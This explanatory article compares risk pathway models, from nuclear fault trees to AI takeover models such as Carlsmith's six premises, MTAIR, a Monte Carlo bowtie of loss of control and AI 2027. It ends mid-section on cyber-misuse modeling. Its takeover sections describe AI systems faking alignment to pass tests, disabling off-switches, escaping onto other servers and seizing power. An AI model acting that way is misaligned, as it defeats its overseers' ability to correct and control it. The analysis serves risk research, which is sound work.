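# Risk pathway models for advanced AI and how to compare their conclusions

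## What is a risk pathway model?

A risk pathway model describes the steps by which an AI capability could lead to a particular harm. Some models include a probability for each step and use these to calculate the overall probability of the harm, while others only describe the steps. Researchers use these models because they cannot estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, as an insurer can with house fires. A well-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of a takeover by power-seeking AI, and other groups have built models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

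The totals from different risk pathway models are hard to compare. Suppose two equally careful experts publish step-by-step models, and one arrives at a 2 percent chance of catastrophe while the other arrives at 20 percent. They may hold different beliefs about AI, but they may also define "catastrophe" differently or divide the path into different steps, or one may report a mean and the other a median. A reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell which of these explains the gap. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that when several groups model the same scenario in different forms, comparing the outputs becomes a problem of its own.

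### The parts of a model

As an invented example, suppose that criminals use an AI system to black out a country's power grid. The path has three steps: someone develops an AI system that can carry out such an attack without expert help, a criminal group uses it to attack the grid, and the grid's defenses fail, leaving the power off for more than a week. The numbers below are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts. The three steps follow a formula that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) quotes from earlier work by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues: the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance of harm if someone does.

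The *hazard* is the source of the risk, here the system's ability to attack a grid. Each step in the pathway is an *event*, which may or may not happen. The *harm* is the damage at the end, such as deaths in hospitals without power. An *endpoint* is narrower than a harm because it is the exact outcome whose probability or size the model estimates. The author should word it so that two people would later agree on whether it had happened, such as "before 2036, at least one blackout of more than a week, caused by a criminal attack with an AI system".

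A *parameter* is a number that the author enters into the model, such as the probability of one step. A *structural assumption* is a choice the author makes, before entering any numbers, about which steps the model contains and how they connect. In the blackout case, leaving out attacks by governments is a structural assumption.

Touzet and colleagues divide modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. Nuclear regulators divide it in nearly the same way with three questions, listed in *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk analysis (Bartel, 2016): what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Multiplying probability by severity gives officials an expected damage they can weigh against costs. If the blackout has a 4 percent chance of happening and would cost 100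 billion dollars, the expected damage is 4 billion dollars.

Touzet and colleagues find that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring what AI systems can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result. A system that does well on a hacking test may still pose little risk to a power grid if nobody with access to the system wants to attack the grid, or if operators can run the grid by hand.

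### One example in four forms

The loosest form is the written scenario, a story with dates and actors. One scenario for the blackout might be that in 2031 a company releases a system that can find and exploit flaws in grid software, a ransomware gang removes the safeguards and uses it to attack a utility, and the utility's operators lose control of their substations and need nine days to restore power. Such a story can include motives and timing that a diagram leaves out. But it gives no overall probability, so a reader cannot tell whether its author puts the risk at one in five or one in a thousand. It is also only one of many stories that fit the same three steps, so it is far less likely than the path as a whole. According to Jackson and colleagues, most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, and researchers convey their uncertainty by discussing it or by exploring several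 scenarios.

To get a total, the author multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Each one after the first must be a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose the author gives a 0.5 chance that the system exists, a 0.4 chance that a group attacks with it given that it exists, and a 0.2 chance that the defenses fail given an attack. The total is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percent. The unconditional chance of an attack is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An author who used that number for the second step would count the uncertainty about the system's existence twice and get 2 percent, half the correct total.

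The 0.4 can't be calculated from a record of past attacks, because no such record exists. The usual substitute is *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from experts. In the Delphi method, for example, panel members answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons given, and they may revise their own. This reduces the influence of dominant personalities. Touzet and colleagues also recommend training experts in calibration (events that an expert calls 40 percent likely should happen about 40 percent of the time), since people tend to overrate the likelihood of events that come easily to mind, such as a recent and much-discussed failure. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw a harder problem, which is that few people know both AI and the field under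 attack well enough to answer.

The author can use the case's three numbers to draw it as an *event tree*, a diagram that runs forward from a starting event and branches at each success or failure. If the starting event is the training of a new generation of AI systems, the tree has four branches.

| Can a system attack a grid? | Does a group attack with it? | Do the defenses fail? | Probability of the branch |
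|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | – | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The tree covers every combination of answers to the three questions, so the probabilities of its branches add up to 1. It also includes near misses, such as an attack that the defenses stop, which is four times as likely as a blackout.

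A *fault tree* runs the other way. The author puts the failure at the top and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it, joined by AND and OR:

```
Blackout of more than a week                    0.04
  AND
   |-- A capable AI system exists               0.5
   |-- A group attacks with it                  0.4 (given the system)
   |-- The defenses fail                        0.2 (given the attack)
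```

This model is *conjunctive* because catastrophe requires every step. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several failures is enough. A tree can combine both structures. For example, the author might split the last line into "operators miss the intrusion" OR "the backup controls fail". If each has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, close to the author's original estimate of 0.2 for the whole step. Engineers call a combination of failures a minimal cut set if it produces the top event and every failure in it is needed. The simple tree has one minimal cut set and the split tree has two, so repairing the backup controls alone would not block the pathway.

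That calculation depends heavily on the failures being unrelated. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. If each pump fails independently one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in ten thousand. If bad maintenance of both pumps causes every failure, they fail together one time in a hundred.

A *Bayesian network* represents such dependencies as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The blackout case becomes a chain: system exists → group attacks → long blackout. In the tables, the probability of an attack is 0.4 if the system exists and 0 if it does not, and the probability of a long blackout is 0.2 if the group attacks and 0 if it does not. The total is the same as before, but the author can also use the network to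 update on new evidence. Suppose 2036 arrives and no group has attacked. The probability of no attack was 0.8, including 0.3 from the case where the system exists. The chance that a capable system exists therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38.

This flexibility requires tables that double in size with each added yes-or-no cause. A yes-or-no variable with three such causes needs a table of eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024, all of which somebody has to fill in. Jackson and colleagues point to this growth as a limit of the method. They add that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

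Each parameter in these diagrams is a single number, though no expert knows that the chance of an attack is 0.4 and not 0.3. *Second-order uncertainty* is uncertainty about what probability to assign, and an author can show it by replacing the number with a distribution. In a simple example, each step has two equally likely values: 0.3 or 0.7 for the system, 0.2 or 0.6 for the attack, and 0.1 or 0.3 for the defenses. The averages are the same as before. If the three values vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations, with totals from 0.006 to 0.126 and an average of 0.04.

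*Monte Carlo simulation* extends this to distributions with too many values to list. A computer draws each parameter at random from its distribution, computes the total, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. That spread can be no more accurate than the distributions the author put in.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Aerospace engineers used fault trees on the Minuteman missile before the nuclear industry adopted them. Reactor analysts had the same difficulty that AI researchers have now, which was a lack of accidents to count. By the mid-1970s, about 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. Earlier attempts to calculate the risk had gone badly. Bartel recounts that General Electric tried in 1953 to calculate the chance of a disaster at the Hanford weapons reactors from chains of small malfunctions,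 but gave up within months, in part because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident somewhere between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per year. The government's own experts did not believe this estimate and traced the error to overlooked common causes of failure, such as badly maintained pumps.

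The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first to complete the full calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people for three years. Their event trees started from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and followed what happened as each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to combine data on pumps, valves and operator errors into a probability that a given safety system would fail, even when no failure data existed for the system as a whole. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that led to a core melt, they estimated a chance of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

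A calculation of this kind covers only the failures that somebody has written down. Rasmussen's team admitted that it could not prove it had found every accident sequence. It was still confident, because it knew where all the significant radioactivity in a plant was, knew that a large release could happen only if the fuel melted, and understood the physics of how the fuel would melt. A review group that the Commission later appointed called mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible" for such trees (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The group judged the method sound but the error bounds greatly understated, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group, said some 40 years later that the study had missed no important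 accident sequence.

The possible failures of an AI system are much harder to list than those of a reactor. The reactor list could be nearly complete because every large accident had to involve the fuel melting, but no single event is common to all the ways a general-purpose AI system can fail. Jackson and colleagues write that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify failures in advance, and that this assumption suits language models poorly because they operate in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Analysts also have no list of parts to work from because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, developers fit an enormous number of variables to data rather than assembling a model from components they designed individually. When a risk pathway involves human attackers, the attackers also learn, so a hundred failed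 phishing attempts shape the next one.

Participants in the workshop concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. The 4 percent figure in the blackout case, for instance, excludes attacks on the grid by an AI system with no criminal involved. Such models can still be useful. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data are inadequate, analysts can still use the trees to map accident sequences, provided they state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to quantify what they cannot.

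### Where two models can differ

Two models of the same danger can differ in endpoint, structure, parameter values and treatment of uncertainty. The table starts from the blackout model, whose total is 0.04, and changes one thing at a time.

| Difference | What the second author does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Counts any attack with the system, whether or not the power fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
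| Structure | Adds a step: the developer fails to cut off the group's access in time (0.5) | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Parameter value | Puts the chance of an attack at 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Reports the median of the eight totals, not their average | 0.03 |

The results range from 2 to 20 percent, and only the changed parameter is clearly a disagreement about the world. The author with the highest figure may agree with the first author on every fact but be answering a different question. The median and the average come from the same inputs, and readers have confused the two before. The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, and according to Lewis and colleagues, some readers mistook them for averages and so thought the study predicted a lower failure rate than it did.

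The added step is harder to classify. If the first author already accounted for the developer's response when choosing 0.4, the second author has counted it twice. If not, the first author left out a real barrier.

Reactor analysts classify uncertainty in a similar way. In 2017 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes three kinds: parameter uncertainty; model uncertainty, where several approaches are defensible and none is clearly more correct; and completeness uncertainty, which concerns contributors missing from the model. Model and completeness uncertainty both belong under structure in the table above. The Commission's list doesn't include endpoints, probably because reactor analysts share a few standard ones, such as the yearly frequency of core damage. AI modelers have no such standard, and their endpoints range from human extinction to dollars of damage per year.

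The guidance also acknowledges that the line between a parameter and a model can blur, since changing a number sometimes amounts to a small change in the model's form. The developer's response in the table is an example. The second author could have kept the structure and instead lowered the chance of a successful misuse from 0.4 to 0.2, and the total would still have been 0.02.

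## How do models of AI takeover get from capability to catastrophe?

In an AI takeover, AI systems permanently take control of humanity's future without people's consent. In the blackout example, a criminal group supplied the motive. A takeover model has no such group, so its author has to explain why an AI system would pursue a harmful goal and how it could overpower the people who built it.

### A fault tree of superintelligence

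In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for a scenario that philosophers and AI researchers had debated for years. In this scenario, people build a *seed AI*, a system that can improve its own software or hardware. Each improved version designs a better one, a process called takeoff, until the result is an *artificial superintelligence*, far more intelligent than humans in every respect. It gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, and uses that lead to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

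The top of the tree has two branches. An AI must gain the advantage, and it must then act unsafely. Each branch needs three conditions:

```
Superintelligence catastrophe
  AND
   |-- An AI gains decisive strategic advantage
   |     AND
   |      |-- Superintelligence through takeoff is possible
   |      |-- Humans create a seed AI
   |      |-- Containment fails
   |
   |-- The AI uses its advantage unsafely
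         AND
          |-- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
          |-- The AI does not make its own goals safe
          |-- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely
```

At this level of the tree, all six conditions must hold, so the total probability is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each were 0.5, the total would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. A condition that is certain doesn't lower the total. Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage, so anyone who agrees with him can set the probability of the last condition to 1.

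Researchers also dispute several of the other conditions. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues doubt that humans will ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, let alone one that improves itself into a superintelligence. Some writers suggest that an AI might make its own goals safe, because any sufficiently intelligent mind will find it worthwhile to cooperate. Steve Omohundro answers that almost any simple goal could be dangerous. For example, an AI whose only goal was to play chess well might hoard the world's resources to play better.

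Barrett and Baum added further layers below these conditions. A seed AI could come from a new design OR from a simulation of a whole human brain, and the simulation would require scanning a brain AND translating the scan into a digital model AND running the model. They also gave many of the lists a box labeled "other". This makes the tree formally complete, but anyone who wants to quantify it has to assign a probability to something nobody has described.

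In a fault tree, the choice between an "and" gate and an "or" gate can matter as much as the choice of events. Barrett and Baum divide containment into limits on takeoff, which stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, and measures to restrain an existing superintelligence. They write in one sentence that containment fails if either part fails, and in the next that both must fail. "Both" fits their definitions, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent cannot gain the advantage. If each part had an independent 50 percent chance of failing, containment would fail 25 percent of the time under "both" and 75 percent of the time under "either".

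Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum deliberately left the type of gate undecided. Designers could give a seed AI safe goals, keep its goals stable as it improves itself, make it open to correction during takeoff, or build in some other protection. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether an AI would need all of them, a kind of doubt that nuclear regulators would call model uncertainty. They therefore labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that an analyst could give a probability to each version.

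The tree also has boxes for decisions, such as setting up review boards for risky research or funding safety research. Arrows run from each decision to the individual events it could affect, because its effect may differ from one event to another. For example, a review board might easily stop a project to build a partly brain-like AI, which could need a large dedicated laboratory, but it might have little power over an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

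Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities in the tree. Many of the parameters were highly uncertain, and they judged that quantifying them rigorously would take far more research than they could fit in one paper. They hoped later work would provide the estimates. In the meantime, they thought the tree could show which early events to monitor and where people could intervene.

Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of the model, that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe. If a superintelligence took over the world and ran it well, the top event would not have occurred.

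### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite view of losing control and assigned a probability to every step. His argument relies less on self-improving AI and on a single system that dominates the world. Many systems may together push humans out of power. They would seek power because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a flawed objective has a reason to acquire them and to resist anyone who tries to take them away.

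The argument concerns *APS systems*, named for three properties. *Advanced capability* means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, business strategy, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans toward objectives. *Strategic awareness* means this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the consequences of gaining or keeping power over humans. A superhuman chess program is not an APS system, because skill at chess doesn't bring much power.

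All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the premises above it. Wording in quotation marks is Carlsmith's, and the rest of the table shortens his text.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| 2. "There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
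| 3. It will be "much harder" to make APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to make ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems "will be exposed to inputs where they seek power" and do great unintended damage (say, over $1 trillion in total) because of flaws in their objectives | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
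| 6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 percent. The 65 percent for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. For a reader certain that APS systems will become feasible by 2070, his other five numbers multiply to 7.9 percent.

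Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build APS systems because planning and awareness of the wider world seem useful for many jobs. His main doubt is that collections of specialized tools, none of them an APS system, might do those jobs equally well.

Carlsmith found the difficulty of alignment much harder to judge. Developers train current systems by selecting for behavior they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives that result. He therefore thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But his premise sets a lower standard, under which the system only has to behave well on the inputs it actually meets, with whatever limits and monitoring people place on it. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might achieve much of this. A dangerous system must also look safe enough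 to deploy. It could pass tests by pretending to be better behaved than it is, though Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behavior and expects developers to be looking for it. It could also be deployed because it is very profitable, or because a company fears falling behind its competitors.

If dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and tempting to deploy, he thinks trillion-dollar damage is more likely than not, since many companies and governments will be able to deploy them and some will be careless. A run of smaller accidents could still prevent it, if people take them seriously. If damage does reach that scale, he puts the chance that humanity permanently loses power at 40 percent. The world might still, in his words, get its act together, but he thinks that is far from certain.

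Carlsmith's final premise, which Barrett and Baum left outside their model, is that permanent, unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could survive one. He gives the premise a probability of 95 percent and admits that he has not thought about it very much.

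The trillion-dollar threshold is in 2021 dollars and covers the combined damage from all the incidents. Carlsmith cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. The threshold separates a very bad accident from a takeover, so a reader can ask how often one would lead to the other. It fits less well with a quiet takeover. If AI systems gained money and influence legally, and people noticed only when they could no longer reverse the process, the damage might never pass a trillion dollars while humans still held power. A reader with such a case in mind must either stretch the definition of damage or leave the case out.

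Carlsmith considers 5 percent a lower bound on the risk of the catastrophe he describes, because it could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes that do not center on power-seeking AI, including those in which people use obedient AI systems to gain power for themselves.

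He also tested how stable his estimate was. Pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Because multiplying many steps may bias the total downward, he tried a version with three premises. He gave 65 percent to APS systems becoming feasible, 35 percent to alignment being much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, and 20 percent to existential catastrophe following. The product is 4.6 percent, close to his original estimate, but he did not consider this much of a check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

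In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell what changed his mind. Raising the alignment premise from 40 to 80 percent would double the original total and would mean he now thinks safe systems are harder to build. Raising the disempowerment premise by the same amount would also double the total, but would mean he now expects people to respond less well to a disaster.

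### The MTAIR map

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment condenses many technical disputes into one number. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes an attempt to lay those disputes out by mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate. The team expanded an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, drawing on a literature review and expert advice, and built it in software that can also hold probabilities.

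The map shows how the answer to one question should affect the answer to another. It starts with inputs such as progress in computer hardware, progress in AI methods, and competition between developers. These affect when and how *high-level machine intelligence* (the team's term for the kind of AI it expects to transform the world) will arrive. The map then covers how fast such AI would improve and whether training might produce a system that pursues goals of its own. It ends with two kinds of failure. In one, a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage and causes an existential catastrophe. In the other, humans lose control gradually, without any AI seizing power.

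One path through the map starts with whether high-level AI will pursue goals at all. If so, it might try to modify itself or design a successor. People also disagree about whether it would succeed. The answer affects how likely a very fast takeoff is, and therefore the chance of catastrophe. Other boxes represent research programs that might prevent this, either by aligning an AI before developers switch it on or by keeping it correctable so that they can fix mistakes as they appear.

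An arrow on the map can represent a reason for a belief as well as a cause. For example, somebody who thinks that small changes in the brain led to a large jump in human intelligence may expect AI to jump as well, so the map can include an arrow from arguments about evolution to the question of takeoff speed. That arrow would make no sense in a fault tree, where arrows represent causes, because human evolution has no effect on how fast AI will improve.

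The map was mainly qualitative, and the team left most of the collecting of expert probabilities for later. In 2023, it published an interactive model with a much simpler core. Users choose a time frame and set a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises with sliders, and the model multiplies the probabilities. Users can also enter distributions instead of single numbers, and compare their answers with those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy had asked to assess the report, who disagreed widely.

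The model then sets this calculation beside arguments from *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. Five such arguments are included:

- Humans displaced other species by being more intelligent, so a new intelligent "species" might displace humans.
- Past predictions of human extinction or collapse have usually been wrong, partly because people act on warnings.
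- It would be surprising if this century happened to be the most important in history, although today's unusually fast economic growth may make that easier to believe.
- Long-range forecasts have a poor record when their authors got little feedback along the way.
- Predictions about transformative technologies have often overestimated their effects.

The user scores the reference-class arguments from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe) and decides how much weight to give these scores relative to the six-premise calculation. If the premises give 5 percent, the reference classes together give 1 percent, and the user gives the premises three times as much weight, a simple weighted average is (3 × 5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 4 percent.

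This lets skeptics include a doubt about the whole argument rather than any single premise. "Arguments like this usually turn out wrong" is a common objection to Carlsmith's report, and it has no obvious place in his chain of premises. However, the arrangement can count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith had the same worry about very specific visions of the future and writes that he tried to allow for it in his six probabilities, so anyone who enters his numbers and then adds a skeptical reference class lowers the estimate again for the same reason. The scores are also no easier to justify than the premises, because nobody has a rule for turning the fate of other species into a probability about AI.

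The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a follow-up project, AMTAIR, which aims to automate this kind of modeling.

### A quantified bowtie

A *bowtie* diagram has a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, joined at one central event. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint from June, applies the form to the period up to 2070. The central event is the loss of human control over advanced AI that can act strategically on its own. Six threats lead to it:

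- an AI that rapidly improves itself
- an AI that seeks power and resources
- an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals
- an AI whose values nobody can correct any longer
- an AI that disables its off-switches
- people who misuse an obedient AI as a weapon

Each threat leads to loss of control only if two or three barriers fail. The researchers multiply the probability of the threat by the probability that each barrier fails. For the AI that pretends, they put the probability of the threat at 0.20. The barriers are training it to accept correction (which fails with probability 0.60), monitoring it (0.50) and alignment techniques that still work on more capable systems (0.45). This gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent. Adding up all six paths gives 12.4 percent. They then give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a median of 12.8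 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

The decimal places imply more precision than the inputs support. The researchers took the inputs from published estimates, often by loose inference, and they note that for many of them no source states the number directly. For the 0.15 probability of rapid self-improvement, they cite Carlsmith's 65 percent for feasible APS systems, a survey of AI experts, and Ord's one-in-ten estimate for unaligned AI. Ord's figure is an estimate of existential catastrophe, so the researchers are using another person's estimate of the final outcome for the first step of their own calculation. They later note that their result agrees with expert estimates, which is not surprising because their inputs came partly from such estimates. They also credit Carlsmith with a figure of about 65 percent for AI systems resisting shutdown, but his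 two 65 percent estimates are for APS systems becoming feasible and for their power-seeking doing great damage.

The range is narrow because the simulation assumes that all the inputs vary independently. In a typical run, some inputs come out high and others low, and the errors largely cancel. But the inputs have a lot in common. The same alignment techniques are a barrier on three of the six paths, and if they fail on one path, they will probably fail on the others. With every input at the low end of its range, the formula gives about 4 percent, and with every input at the high end, it gives about 30 percent. In the researchers' own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together took the result from 8.2 to 17.9 percent, well outside the reported range.

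The threats also overlap. An AI that pretends to share its developers' goals may do so to gain power, and may disable its off-switch along the way. But the researchers treat these as separate events and add them together.

The right side of the bowtie lists six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with severity scores between 7 and 10. The researchers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if humans lose control, and conclude that measures to limit the damage would work in most scenarios. This appears to be a mistake, because by their own formula the 1.85 already includes the roughly 13 percent chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because they add up consequences that can occur together. The calculation therefore doesn't support their conclusion about limiting the damage.

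The bowtie diagram is useful because it shows safeguards before and after the loss of control in one picture, which Carlsmith's chain does not. But the 12.8 percent estimate should not count as new evidence about the risk, since it mostly repackages earlier guesses.

### A takeover as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one future scenario in detail. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems whose main strength is AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 has sped up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace. Each system helps build the next, and during 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task.

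Most of Carlsmith's premises have a counterpart in the plot. The incentives come from a race with China and with other American companies. The alignment problem appears when OpenBrain trains its systems to follow a written list of rules but cannot check whether they have adopted the rules or only learned to appear to follow them. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection if it escaped, but the team cannot tell whether it would want to.

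AI 2027 is a scenario written in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025. Each later period was written by asking what would happen next, until the story reached an ending. That draft was then thrown out and the process started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. In the first ending completed, the race continues and superintelligent AI takes over. A more hopeful ending, in which developers slow down, was written afterward from roughly the same starting point.

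AI 2027 gives no probability for the story as a whole or for either ending. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team, and that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. Some errors are unavoidable in a story this detailed. If a story had 20 independent details, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them were right would be only 12 percent. But the main claim, that automated AI research could lead to a takeover within a few years, could still be right even if some of the details are wrong.

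When AI 2027 was published, the year in its title was the writers' most likely single year for AI that matches humans generally, but their median estimates were somewhat later because the remaining probability was spread over many later years. They consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they could extend existing trends. After that, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and they think progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they describe.

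*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the race ending of *AI 2027* the only realistic one and says the other contains wildly optimistic miracles. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests that the piece can be read as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction.

Some of the plot depends on timing. Chinese leaders consider whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, because they may get only one chance. Their timing depends on how fast the models improve and how fast OpenBrain tightens its security. Carlsmith's chain would not show any of this separately, only as part of the probability of strong incentives or of careless deployment.

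### The models side by side

| Model | Steps | Logic | Endpoint | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Six main conditions, from a possible takeoff to an AI that nothing deters | Fault tree: AND at the top, with AND, OR and "AND/OR?" below; no probabilities | Global catastrophe, such as extinction; loss of control alone does not count | None |
| Carlsmith | Six premises, from feasible APS systems to existential catastrophe | Conjunctive: a product of conditional probabilities | Existential catastrophe through permanent, unintended disempowerment | By 2070 |
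| MTAIR map | Linked questions about AI progress, takeoff, alignment and failure | Network of influences, not all of them causal; mainly qualitative | Existential catastrophe after an AI gains decisive advantage, or gradual loss of control | None fixed |
| MTAIR interactive model | Carlsmith's six premises, plus five reference-class arguments | Product of the premises, weighted against the reference-class scores | Existential catastrophe from AI | The user's choice; 2070 by default |
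| *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment* | Six threats with barriers, one central event, six consequences with barriers | Barrier failures multiplied along each path, then a sum over the paths | Loss of human control, with a separate severity score | To 2070 |
| *AI 2027* | Dated events, from early AI agents to superintelligence | One story with two endings; no overall probability | AI takeover in the race ending; a more hopeful outcome in the slowdown ending | From mid-2025, with AI surpassing humans at every task during 2027 |

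## How do risk assessment models link an AI system's abilities to harm?

Takeover models start from AI systems that nobody has built yet, but developers and regulators more often have to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to release. Because they can test that system, the risk models made for them start from what it can do and work forward to the damage that criminals or hostile states could cause with it.

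Most large developers do not yet use models of this kind. Their safety frameworks instead require extra safeguards when a system crosses a capability threshold. Microsoft's framework, for example, rates a system as high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to cyberattackers of low to medium skill. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's success or scale from using AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers can interpret words like "meaningful" as they please, and that a yes-or-no cutoff hides how likely the harm is. The paper also notes that many companies compare a new system with earlier AI systems, not with attackers who have no AI, so the accepted level of risk can rise with each release.

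The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises readers of *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to start from the most severe outcomes and to state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources. The research organization SaferAI also puts a number on each assumption.

### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks that a largely overlapping team built with this method.

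The researchers first chose scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a vector (the type of attack). They classified actors on a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from OC1, amateur hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An OC1 attacker has several days and up to $1,000 to spend, while an OC3 group resembles ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The lists of actors, targets and vectors gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers dropped implausible cases and near-duplicates, and favored attacks that were common in the past and in which they expected AI to help. This selection leans toward familiar attacks and would exclude, for instance, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars on its own. The researchers think this is acceptable because their models cover only the next 12 months.

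In the second step, they break each scenario into four factors:

```
expected damage per year =
    number of actors
  x attempts per actor per year
  x probability that an attempt succeeds
  x damage per success
```

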